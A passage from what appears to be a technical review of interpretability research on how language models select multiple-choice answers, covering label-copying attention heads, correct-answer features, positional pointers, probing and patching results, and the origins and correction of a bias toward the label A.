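| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HaluDialogue | 18.9% | 68.7% |

HaluDialogue tests whether a model can recognize made-up content in dialogues. Reading a single head helped most where the model's own answers were poor. An accuracy of 18.9 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four real options, so the model may often have chosen one of the extra options. Where the model handled the format well, reading a single head helped little or not at all.

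The labeled questions that Tulchinskii and colleagues needed to select the head can't explain its 25-point gain on HellaSwag over the model's ordinary answers, which had no such help. Choosing one of 1,024 heads leaves too little freedom to learn the answers to thousands of new questions, so the information must already have been in the head. When the prompt included solved examples, the model's own answers reflected some of that information too.

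Tulchinskii and colleagues call these units select-and-copy heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the stable ones are in layers 12 to 21 of 32. On a simple task that asks for the option matching a given word, the best 20 heads scored at least 98.5 per cent in each of four languages. Zeroing the outputs of all select-and-copy heads brought accuracy on real questions close to chance. Zeroing a head can disturb the model in unnatural ways, but a comparison with removing the same number of random heads makes this unlikely to explain the whole drop.

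Despite their name, these heads may be more like Chinchilla's content gatherers than its correct-letter heads. Like the content gatherers, they attend to the end of the correct option, where the model has already processed the option's text. The match isn't certain, because in some models reading from the label also worked.

Attention alone did not reliably identify the heads that select the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked heads without using the right answers, by how much attention each head gave to the options and how strongly that attention varied between options. This ranking put one of the best heads in Llama 3.1 8B near the top, but other high-scoring heads selected answers badly.

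The labels can also affect how well attention picks out an option. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 formats that combined four sets of labels, four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options. One model moved from second-to-last to first when the format changed, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 percentage points.

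Rosenthal and colleagues report that the set of labels directly affects how reliable the attention patterns are for selecting an option. They also found a cause in tokenization, which happens before any attention head runs. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket and the letter A into one token, so the prompt has no separate A token for a head to copy. Several models did worse in such formats. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the labels separate, varied least. Whether the attention patterns are unreliable or the label lacks its own token, an attention map could show weak attention to the label in either case, but changing the attention weights would not restore a token missing from the prompt.

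### From where a head attends to what it writes

Direct logit attribution can be extended to show which tokens a head's contribution comes from. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, calculate the contribution of token $j$ through one head to the score of answer $y$:

$$\phi_j = a_j \; u_y \cdot (v_j W_O)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. The sum of $\phi_j$ over all tokens is the head's total direct contribution before the division by $r$. In an example from the paper, one head gives a token an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the answer's score, while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

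Gema and colleagues tested the method on questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where the answer doesn't repeat the words of the fact. They scored each head by how much more it contributed from the passage containing the fact than from other text of the same length. They then replaced the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads with an average query. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered a measure of overlap with the right answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing the same to 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model outputs, lowered it only to 0.292.

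That earlier method differs in several ways, so Gema and colleagues also repeated their own procedure with attention weights in place of $\phi_j$. Lower scores mean that the removed heads mattered more:

| Model | Heads removed | Chosen by contribution | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

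On two other models, the methods performed about equally. Including the value and output matrix made the choice of heads more reliable overall, but attention weights alone were sometimes as good or better. The ranking also doesn't show that each head matters by itself. Ranking heads by patching instead produced only two of the same top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B.

The study didn't use multiple-choice questions, but the formula could help with them. If a head adds 1.4 to the logit of B, the formula would show how much of that comes from the label B, the line break after yellow and each of the other tokens. This could distinguish a head that copies the label directly from one that fetches it from the end of the option. It would still miss content gatherers, which mainly act by changing the queries of later heads.

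### Shared keys and values

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by making several heads share a key and a value, though each head keeps its own query. The heads in these models are therefore less separate than Chinchilla's. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) claims that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in fewer heads, and that it matters more than model size.

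He compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which share keys and values. Their sizes ranged from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, continuing repeated sequences of tokens and recalling facts. For each task, he removed the most important heads one after another until performance had fallen by 80 per cent:

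| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 heads | 22 heads | 50 heads |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 heads | 28 heads | 93 heads |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 head | 6 heads | 1 head |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head | 6 heads | 1 head |

The counts are not directly comparable because removing one key and value in Qwen2.5 affects all the heads that share them, which is six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the largest. That alone could explain much of the gap on names and repeated sequences, but not a gap of 50 or 93 to 1 on facts. The paper also gives inconsistent counts for the smallest Qwen model on facts, with one removal in a table and eight in the text.

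A more serious problem is that, in the two larger Qwen models, the same shared key and value in the first attention layer dominate the results for both names and facts. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing part of that layer may damage the model's processing of text in general. Venkatesh shows that removing heads in later layers does no such damage, but this doesn't establish that the first-layer heads do anything specific to either task.

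Larger Pythia models also don't consistently spread tasks over more heads. On the facts that each model knew, the number of heads fell from 36 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 in the largest. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require matched models trained with and without them.

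None of his tasks requires a model to choose a label. In a model with grouped-query attention, removing the key and value of a correct-letter head would also disable the other query heads that share them. To find out which head fetches the label, an analyst would have to replace the output of each query head separately.

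## How the model picks an option before it picks a label

The heads in Chinchilla that fetch a label depend on an earlier signal about which option is right. Researchers have proposed two explanations for how a model produces that signal.

In the marking account, the model evaluates each option as it processes it. The state at the end of "yellow" in the corn question would contain a correct-answer feature, a direction in the internal states that is strong at right options and weak at wrong ones. Attention heads at the final colon could use this feature to find the right option. In the pointer account, the model represents the right option by its position, such as "second line", and then looks up the label at that position.

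A model could both mark the options and work out the position of its answer, because it has to work out the position from something and the marks would be a convenient basis. The accounts conflict only if the model can't mark the options while processing them, or if it copies the label from the marked option without using a position.

### Splitting an attention score into features

To find out why a head attends to one option and not another, an analyst can split its attention score into products of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild each internal state from a few directions out of a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and the state at a position becomes a weighted sum:

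$$x = \sum_f a_f v_f + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ at that position, $v_f$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A head's query and key are both linear functions of the residual stream, so the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ also splits into a sum:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

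The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term pairs one component at the final token with one at the token that the head might attend to. In this invented example, two terms make up the score for the right option:

| Component at the final token | Component at the right option | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | "Correct answer" | 1 |
| "Multiple-choice question" | "Correct answer" | 2 |

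If the two wrong options each score zero, the head's softmax over the three options gives the right one a weight of 0.91. Without the "multiple-choice question" feature, that weight would fall to 0.58, which is still the largest of the three.

The split explains the score but not the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for features that keep a head from attending to a token. In models that rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

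*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits attention scores in another way. Its method looks for small sets of directions in which a head's queries and keys align, producing high attention scores.

### Moving the correct-answer feature

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended and listed 1776, 1945 and 1865 with the labels A, B and C. The model answered B. Their team's earlier method had shown that information from the label B reached the output, but not why the model had attended to B instead of A.

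They had a hypothesis with four steps:

1. The model copies "B" from the label to the token 1945.
2. A correct-answer feature becomes active at 1945.
3. Heads at the final token attend to 1945 because of this feature, and bring back "B".
4. This leads later heads to attend to the label B itself.

The split scores supported the third step. A fairly small group of heads carried the information, and the correct-answer features combined with the query bias to raise these heads' scores. The scores rose further when features at the final token indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question.

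The researchers then edited the correct-answer features in these heads' keys. They weakened the features at the 1945 option and, in further runs, also added them to the 1776 or the 1865 option. The model's answer changed with the features. Because the researchers edited only the keys, the edits must have changed the answer by changing where the heads attended. The features were therefore more than a by-product of an answer the model had already reached.

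The experiment is less precise about where the mark is. For each option, the edited stretch ran from its text to the start of the next option's text, so it also included the next label. The heads could have read the mark for 1945 at the year, the line break or the label C. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the researchers could only partly trace the mark's origin. The mark seemed to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error terms obscured the rest.

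Another of their experiments suggests how a model could mark an option without first working out the answer. Haiku had to say whether the color of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the color back to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first retrieved "yellow" and then compared it with the color in the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

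A list of options would suit this kind of check, since the model could mark each option as soon as it reaches it. But the banana question had no list, so it is unknown whether these heads mark options.

### A position that the model can look up

The pointer account comes from research on how models keep track of pairs. If a text says that Ann lives in Rome and Bob in Oslo, the model has to link each person to the right city. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) traces the idea to Feng and Steinhardt, who proposed in 2024 that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, called a binding identifier. In the same year, Dai and colleagues found that models encode the order in which the pairs appear in a small number of directions, as an ordering identifier.

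*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a patching test to show that a head transfers such a tag rather than the answer itself. In a simplified version of the test, one prompt is "Ann Rome, Bob Oslo, Ann" and the other is "Bob Oslo, Ann Rome, Ann". Both should continue with Rome. If a head carries "first pair", patching its output from the first prompt into the second should make the model output Oslo, which is wrong in both prompts. A head that carries "Rome" could not have this effect. In the model tested, the effect came mainly from two heads in the first layer.

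Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the same logic to multiple-choice questions in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that analyze the inside of models. They wrote the pointer account as a short program with two variables. One holds the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4, and the other holds the label at that position. They then patched states between prompts and counted how often the model's output matched the program's.

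The prompts can differ in the position of the right option, in the labels, or in both. Changing both separates the two variables:

| Prompt | Options in order | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the patch | A grey, B yellow, C blue, D pink | B |
| Supplies the patch | Q grey, Z blue, R yellow, X pink | R |

If the patch transfers the position, the model should output C, the label on the third line of the receiving prompt. If it transfers the label, the model should output R, which doesn't appear in that prompt.

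Mueller and colleagues tried this with the whole residual stream at a token and with selected parts of it. Their most successful method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a set of directions so that swapping only those directions produces the output that the program predicts. The table gives the percentage of matching outputs at the best layer:

| Questions | Model | Position, whole state | Position, DAS | Label, whole state | Label, DAS |
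|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Colors | Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Colors | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| School science | Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| School science | Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 84 | 100 | 99 |

The label scores of 100 are expected, because the state at the last token after the last layer fully determines the output. The position scores are more informative. They average over the three ways of changing the prompt, and position and label predict the same output only when the position alone changes, so a state that carried only the label would score about a third. Even the whole states scored far higher than that at their best layer, so the models use something close to a position.

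In Gemma's middle layers, Mueller and colleagues could isolate the right option's position in the list, first at that option's label and then at the last token. The label comes before the option's text, so it can't encode that the option is right. But it could encode the option's position, which the model might then copy to the option's text.

DAS trains on the outputs that the program predicts, so it could find directions that have the right effect when swapped even if the model doesn't normally use them that way. This risk is smaller for the position, where DAS could use only 16 directions, than for the label, where it could use half of the residual stream. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions. Such methods can fit more patterns, so a high score from them is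 weaker evidence that the model itself uses the variable.

MIB also gives a reason for caution about features from sparse autoencoders, which Kamath and colleagues rely on. On the Colors questions, selected features reached 65 per cent for the position in both Gemma and Llama, while selected plain entries from the same states reached 84 per cent in Gemma and 73 per cent in Llama. A readable feature isn't necessarily the unit the model computes with, though Anthropic's autoencoders for Haiku may be better than the public ones that Mueller and colleagues used.

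The program takes the position as given, so MIB's results don't show how the model works it out. They support the second half of the pointer account but don't rule out that marks on the options supply the first half.

### Reading the winner after the last option

Wong and colleagues looked for both marks and positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions and a version of the Colors questions that replaces each object with "this object", so the models can't answer from memory. All prompts ended with "Answer:" followed by an opening bracket.

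They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an option was right from the model's internal state at the line break after that option. The paper describes the target both as the right option and as the model's choice, which differ wherever the model is wrong. On new science questions, the probe worked poorly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed good until the end. Without retraining, it also ranked the right option first on every Colors question, from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and from layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. The Colors result alone would be weak evidence, because the right option there repeats a word from the prompt.

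The label after an option seems to carry some of the mark too. When Wong and colleagues plotted the states at the labels on the Colors questions, the points for each label split further by whether the option before it was right. This is one reason to take the edited stretches in the Haiku experiment seriously, because each included the next label.

A second probe predicted which of the four options was correct from the model's activations at a single token after the whole list. It worked in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer", but only in late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

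These results can't separate "B" from "second line", so Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the option texts in place and tested the same probe again:

| Where the probe reads | Tested on the position of the right option | Tested on its new label |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Works well in middle layers | Fails in all layers |
| Last tokens before the answer | Fails in late layers | Almost always right in late layers |

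If the labels are in the order C, A, D, B and yellow is on the second line, the probe predicts "B", the usual label of the second line, at the line break. At the final bracket, it predicts "A", yellow's label in this prompt. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option by its position and later converts this choice into a label. The patching results for Olmo suggested the same order.

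The test shows what the probe's directions encode, but the line break could still contain information about the label in other directions. A probe trained on shuffled labels might find it.

### Patching the marks and the winner

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also patched the directions that their probes had found. For the probe that judges single options, they changed the state in one direction only. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the patched state is:

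$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{corrupted}} + (w \cdot x_{\text{clean}} - w \cdot x_{\text{corrupted}})\, w$$

If the state has a value of 5 along $w$ in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, the patch adds 4 units of $w$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Suppose yellow has the label B and grey has C in the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt swaps either the two labels or the two texts, so yellow now has C and grey has B. The researchers patched both options and matched them between the runs in two ways. Matching by text gives yellow its own value from the clean run. Matching by label gives grey, which is now labeled B, the value yellow had in the clean run.

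The table shows how far each patch restored the logit of B, the clean answer, where 0 is no effect and 1 is full restoration:

| Model and change | By text, one direction | By text, whole state | By label, one direction | By label, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels swapped | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama, texts swapped | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, labels swapped | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
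| Qwen, texts swapped | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues read the one-direction results as a sign that this feature is tied more to the label than to the text. The marking account explains the results more simply. Yellow is the right answer in both runs, so its mark is about equally strong in both, and copying it from yellow to yellow should change little. Matching by label instead copies yellow's mark to grey, and the model then favors grey's label. This is the same kind of effect as in Haiku, and it is strong in Llama and partial in Qwen.

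A pure pointer account does not explain one of the whole-state results. When only the labels differ and the researchers match by text, yellow is on the same line in both runs. A model that used only "second line" and then looked up the label there would still output C. The patch instead restored B's logit completely in Llama and by about three quarters in Qwen. The states at the line breaks must therefore contain information about the label that the model uses. The first step of the hypothesis about Haiku, in which the model copies "B" to the option text, would produce this result.

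These scores use the logit of one label rather than the difference between two labels' logits. A patch that raised the logits of all the labels would also score well, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the contrast between the columns.

Wong and colleagues got a very different result when they patched the part of the state that the four-way probe reads, replacing it one token at a time. At the line break after the last option, this had a negligible effect on the answer, although the probe could read the right option there. The same was true at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply only at the final bracket, just before the model outputs the label.

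### What "decided" can mean

Probes can predict the right option before the model reaches the answer prompt. This is weaker evidence than Wong and colleagues need for their claim that the model has already committed to an option, because a probe can make correct predictions from information that doesn't cause the model's answer.

The patch after the last option may have done so little because the probe found directions that correlate with the winner but that later layers don't use. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that high probe accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the information in that form. Another possible explanation is that the winner is represented in several places. A patch at the last line break leaves the marks at the options unchanged, and if heads at the final bracket use those marks directly, they will restore the original answer.

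The patches of single options make the latter explanation attractive, because marks at the options did affect the answer. On this reading, the model has evaluated the options by the end of the list, and an observer can already tell which will win, but the model makes the comparison that determines its output at the final bracket. The summary at the last line break would then be a side effect or one of several copies.

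Wong and colleagues point out that the two patching experiments are not directly comparable, because one changes a single direction and the other changes several. Blocking attention would be a more direct test. If the model still answered correctly when the final tokens could attend to the last line break but not to the options before it, the line break would contain a usable decision. If the model failed, the winner that the probe reads there would not be enough to produce the answer.

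Both models are fairly small, and Wong and colleagues used one prompt format. A different format could put the information at other tokens.

### Options before the question

The post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that marks can't be the main mechanism. A mark at the end of an option can depend only on the text up to that point, which isn't always enough to determine whether the option is correct. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the first option is neither right nor wrong until the second appears. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark any of them while processing them.

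Llama models can nevertheless answer such prompts. The post's author chose three combinations of model and question set with at least 90 per cent accuracy in both orders. They included a 70-billion-parameter model on school science questions and two 3-billion-parameter models on simpler tasks. For each order, the author listed the heads with the largest direct effects on the right label, which together made up 80 per cent of the direct effect. The lists were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both orders. The author infers that the model uses a similar mechanism in both orders, and that this mechanism can't rely on marks made during the first pass over the options.

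However, direct contributions mostly identify the heads that write the label, which is the last step. Both orders end with that step, so the same heads could write the label after quite different computations. Two prompts could use different content gatherers and still produce the same list of heads, because content gatherers may have little direct effect.

The author similarly notes that the list gives an incomplete picture, and that a mechanism based on marks might work through indirect effects or share its heads with the other mechanism. The experiments cover only the Llama 3 family. The theoretical argument rules out marks only as a general explanation, so a model could still use them where possible, perhaps as an aid to something else.

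The choice of test cases also favors the author's conclusion. Requiring high accuracy both with the question first and with the options first excludes cases where a model depends on seeing the question first. The author calls the difference between the two orders fairly small, but the post's table includes larger differences. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.6 per cent with the question first and 55.2 per cent with the options first.

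Ok and Lee found a similar problem with questions about a passage. When the options came before the passage, the states at the options could not include information from it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, with no change to the model. The model could then evaluate the options at the repeated tokens, with the passage available. Ok and Lee note that a model could in principle match the options to the passage in a single step at the end, but the models they tested didn't fully make up for the missing information that way.

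Models can therefore answer without marks, but they often do better when they can evaluate the options while processing them. When the options come before the question, an attention head at the final token might instead compare the question's content with the text of each option.

### Different heads at different tokens

The correct-answer features in Haiku seem to contradict the results for Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues saw no sign that the average query of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads generally favored right answers, but in Haiku the constant bias on the query side matched the correct-answer features.

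The heads in the two studies attend to different tokens. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the labels. Each label comes before its option's text, so it can't contain a mark that the option is correct, and a query for right answers would have nothing to match there. The heads in Haiku attend to a stretch of tokens that begins with the option text, where such a mark can exist.

According to Lieberum and colleagues, the query of a correct-letter head has one part that matches any label and another that picks out the "Nth label". The second part has to come from earlier heads, such as the content gatherers. These attend to the right option's text, as the heads in Haiku seem to do. The hypothesis about Haiku also includes a fourth step, in which later heads attend to the label itself. The two studies may therefore describe consecutive steps of a similar process, with the Haiku heads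 acting as content gatherers.

The LessWrong author's work suggests that one model can contain both kinds of head. Some of the Llama heads it categorizes attend to the line break after the right option, and others attend to that option's label. An analyst who looked only at the label heads would see no use of marks in that model either.

The signal passed between the two steps may differ between models. It could be a position, as in MIB's program, or the letter itself, as in the hypothesis about Haiku. It could also be a mixture, since Chinchilla's correct-letter heads responded partly to the place in the list and partly to the particular letters. Splitting the scores of Chinchilla's content gatherers in the same way would test the link between the studies. If those heads find the right option by a mark, their average query should match the keys at the end of right options, even though the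 correct-letter heads' average query did not match the keys at the right labels.

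## Why a model outputs the wrong label

Suppose yellow is on line B of the corn question and a model outputs A. At least four failures could produce that letter:

| Failure | What happens inside the model | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nothing favors yellow over the other options | Probes and correct-answer features don't favor yellow |
| Binding failure | Yellow wins, but the wrong letter reaches the final token | The position is right after the list, and the label is wrong at the end |
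| Preference | Some components favor A, or the first line, on every question | Their contribution barely changes when the right answer moves |
| Withholding | Yellow is marked as right, but something in the context keeps the mark from deciding the answer | The mark still favors yellow, and weakening a refusal feature brings B back |

These failures can occur together, since a slight preference for A decides the answer when the model has only weak evidence for yellow.

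The two probes that Wong and colleagues trained could help distinguish ignorance from binding failure. If the probe after the last option points to the second line and the probe at the final bracket points to A, the model picked an option but failed to connect it to the right label. Wong and colleagues didn't test this on biased answers. A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence of ignorance, because the information may be in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

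### Right information behind wrong answers

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measures how often a model's internal state contains the right answer when its output is wrong. The task has no labeled options, but like label binding, it requires the model to link two items within a prompt. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words and adds 64 random tokens, and the model must give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so neither the model nor the probe can have learned them in training.

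The probe reads the model's state at the last token. On questions the models got wrong, its accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among the eight action words, across 14 models. It also gave different answers when the researchers kept the same list but asked about another noun, so it wasn't just picking the most recent word.

The probe identified the right word on 29 per cent of errors for the median model and 65 per cent for the model where it did best. On the remaining errors, the model may have lacked the information, or the probe may have missed it.

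*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a higher figure for a related task. When the model output the wrong candidate, a probe on the last layer found the right value 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. The last layer's state, which directly produces the output, can therefore contain the right value even when another value gets the highest score.

To test whether such information can affect the answer, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. On a version of the task with six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected only 2 to 18 per cent of the errors. The push towards the probe's answer also made the models get between 3 and 36 per cent of their originally correct answers wrong.

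This result shows that the model had usable information about the answer, but not why the model didn't use it. Binding failure, preference and withholding can all leave the right answer readable in the internal states. To tell these causes apart, an analyst has to find out what overrode the right answer.

### The preference for A in GPT-2

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of a preference for A in the four sizes of GPT-2, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested only questions whose right answer was not A, so every A was an error. The table gives the percentage of A's on four of their five question sets:

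| Questions | Options | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| School science | 4 | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| Common sense | 5 | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

The preference for A is extreme in the medium and large models but less consistent in the other two. The small model chose A on the names questions no more often than expected by chance, and the XL model mostly avoided A on the logic questions.

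Li and Gao projected the output of each feed-forward layer onto the vocabulary and compared the scores of A and the right label. The layers that favored A most were near the end of each model, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. The last one or two layers favored the right label, but not by enough to offset the earlier layers.

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of stored value vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern detector responds. Li and Gao traced much of the preference for the label A to one or a few of these vectors per model. The tokens most promoted by one such vector in GPT-2 Large include "A", "An" and "Aires", while the vector in GPT-2 Medium promotes "a", "an" and "another". Part of the preference may therefore come from ordinary English words, since learning to produce the article "a" could also raise the score of the label A.

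Two attention heads in each model also contributed to the preference. In an example from GPT-2 Small, both heads attended more to label A than to the correct label, B.

Li and Gao then edited the value vectors directly. If $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix for label $y$, the edit is:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - u_{\text{A}} + 8\,u_{\text{right}}$$

The evaluation used questions that the original model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy started at zero. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose to between 96.7 and 100 per cent on every question set.

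These scores greatly overstate how well the edit works. As the formula is written, it adds eight times the output vector of the right label, so the edit itself supplies the answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues did something similar to check their code, adding the difference between the right and wrong answers' output vectors at the end of the model. This corrected 99 to 100 per cent of errors, as it should in any model. Removing a preference can't give GPT-2 Large the knowledge to answer 96.7 per cent of hard science questions. The test also leaves out questions whose answer is A, where moving the model away from A would reduce accuracy.

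The edit shows that a single vector can strongly affect the output. Changing attention was much less effective. When Li and Gao swapped a head's contributions from A and from the right label, GPT-2 Medium reached over 90 per cent accuracy on the names questions but less than 4 per cent on a set about comparing years. GPT-2 XL stayed below 13 per cent on every set. The swap also uses the right answer, so even these low figures overstate how well it works.

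To check for side effects, Li and Gao gave the edited models the original names and years tasks, without answer options. The models scored between 79 and 91 per cent on names and at least 96 per cent on years. Li and Gao acknowledge some damage but do not consider it serious.

A simpler remedy was to include one solved example in the prompt. Without any edit, this gave an average accuracy of 23 to 47 per cent, depending on the model. The result is modest, but it doesn't depend on giving the model the right answer.

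### A letter and a place in Llama 2

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that some components of Llama 2 7B favor the letter A, while others favor whichever option is listed first.

The preference for the letter A was in the feed-forward layers. Zhou and colleagues projected these layers' value vectors onto the vocabulary and added up each label's scores among the vectors that strongly promote labels. A had the highest total. The calculation uses only the model's weights and no prompt, so the content of a question can't have caused the result.

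The preference for the first option was in an attention head. The head favored whichever option came first, regardless of which was right, and still did so after the researchers reordered the options.

A component that favors A isn't necessarily biased, because A may be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore require a biased component to affect the labels, to favor some of them over others, and to do so by nearly the same amount on every question. For a value vector, they measure the last of these by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the vector's strength divided by its mean. Here are two invented vectors that both promote A:

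| Vector | Strength on four questions | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Selective | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 2 | 1.73 |

Both vectors add the same amount to A on average, but one adds about the same amount whatever the question, while the other adds more for some questions than for others. Those may be the questions whose answer is A, so removing the second vector could harm the model.

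UniBias removes the components that meet all three conditions. Zhou and colleagues report that this significantly improved performance across 12 data sets and made the model less sensitive to the format of the prompt. They choose the thresholds by a search, so which components count as biased depends partly on tuning. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses UniBias as a baseline, notes that the edited model takes essentially no longer to run than the original.

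### When only the labels change

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, kept the questions and the order of the options and changed only the labels. They tested five models on MMLU and on the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE, a benchmark of reading tests. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model and questions | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 36.5% | 25.5% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
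| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 62.6% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, RACE middle school | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B, RACE middle school | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

The gap between the best and worst labels was roughly 10 points on average and reached 25.9 points for Mistral 7B. Most of the gap comes from the Roman numerals. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". Without the Roman numerals, the gap for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B is at most 2.2 points on any of the three question sets. Llama 2 70B had a gap of less than five points on each of the three sets.

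An uneven preference among the labels could contribute to this gap, but binding failure is more likely to be the main cause. The questions and options are the same in each column, and Mistral 7B can answer many of the questions when the labels are familiar.

Yang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads in Llama 2 7B responsible for the change. They inserted each head's output from a prompt with different labels and measured the effect on the right label's logit. Only a few heads had a sizable effect, almost all between layers 15 and 25. The two most important heads attended mainly to the labels, while heads with small effects spread their attention over the question and the options.

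Yang and colleagues conclude that the important heads rely too much on the labels. But this experiment would also pick out heads that fetch labels correctly, because their output must change when the labels change. One of the two heads attended most to the label the model chose, much like a correct-letter head in Chinchilla.

When Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the top 32 attention heads to zero, accuracy on MMLU rose from 25.5 to 32.5 per cent with Roman numerals as labels, but fell from 36.5 to 34.5 per cent with the letters A to D. These heads therefore seem to reduce accuracy when the labels are unfamiliar and improve it slightly when they are familiar.

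Their remedy, CEDE, is less drastic. It assumes that a head's average output over many questions and label sets, $\bar{v}$, reflects its bias, and that the difference from this average carries the answer. The edit enlarges that difference:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha e\,(v - \bar{v})$$

Here $e$ is larger for heads with a greater effect, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Unlike Li and Gao's edit, this one doesn't use the right answer to the question. The table shows its effects in Llama 2 7B, in percentage points:

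| Questions | Gap between best and worst labels, before | After | Change in accuracy with A–D | Change with i–iv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.6 | 3.7 | +1.6 | +10.3 |
| RACE middle school | 23.5 | 11.9 | +2.1 | +13.2 |
| RACE high school | 14.0 | 10.2 | +1.2 | +5.4 |

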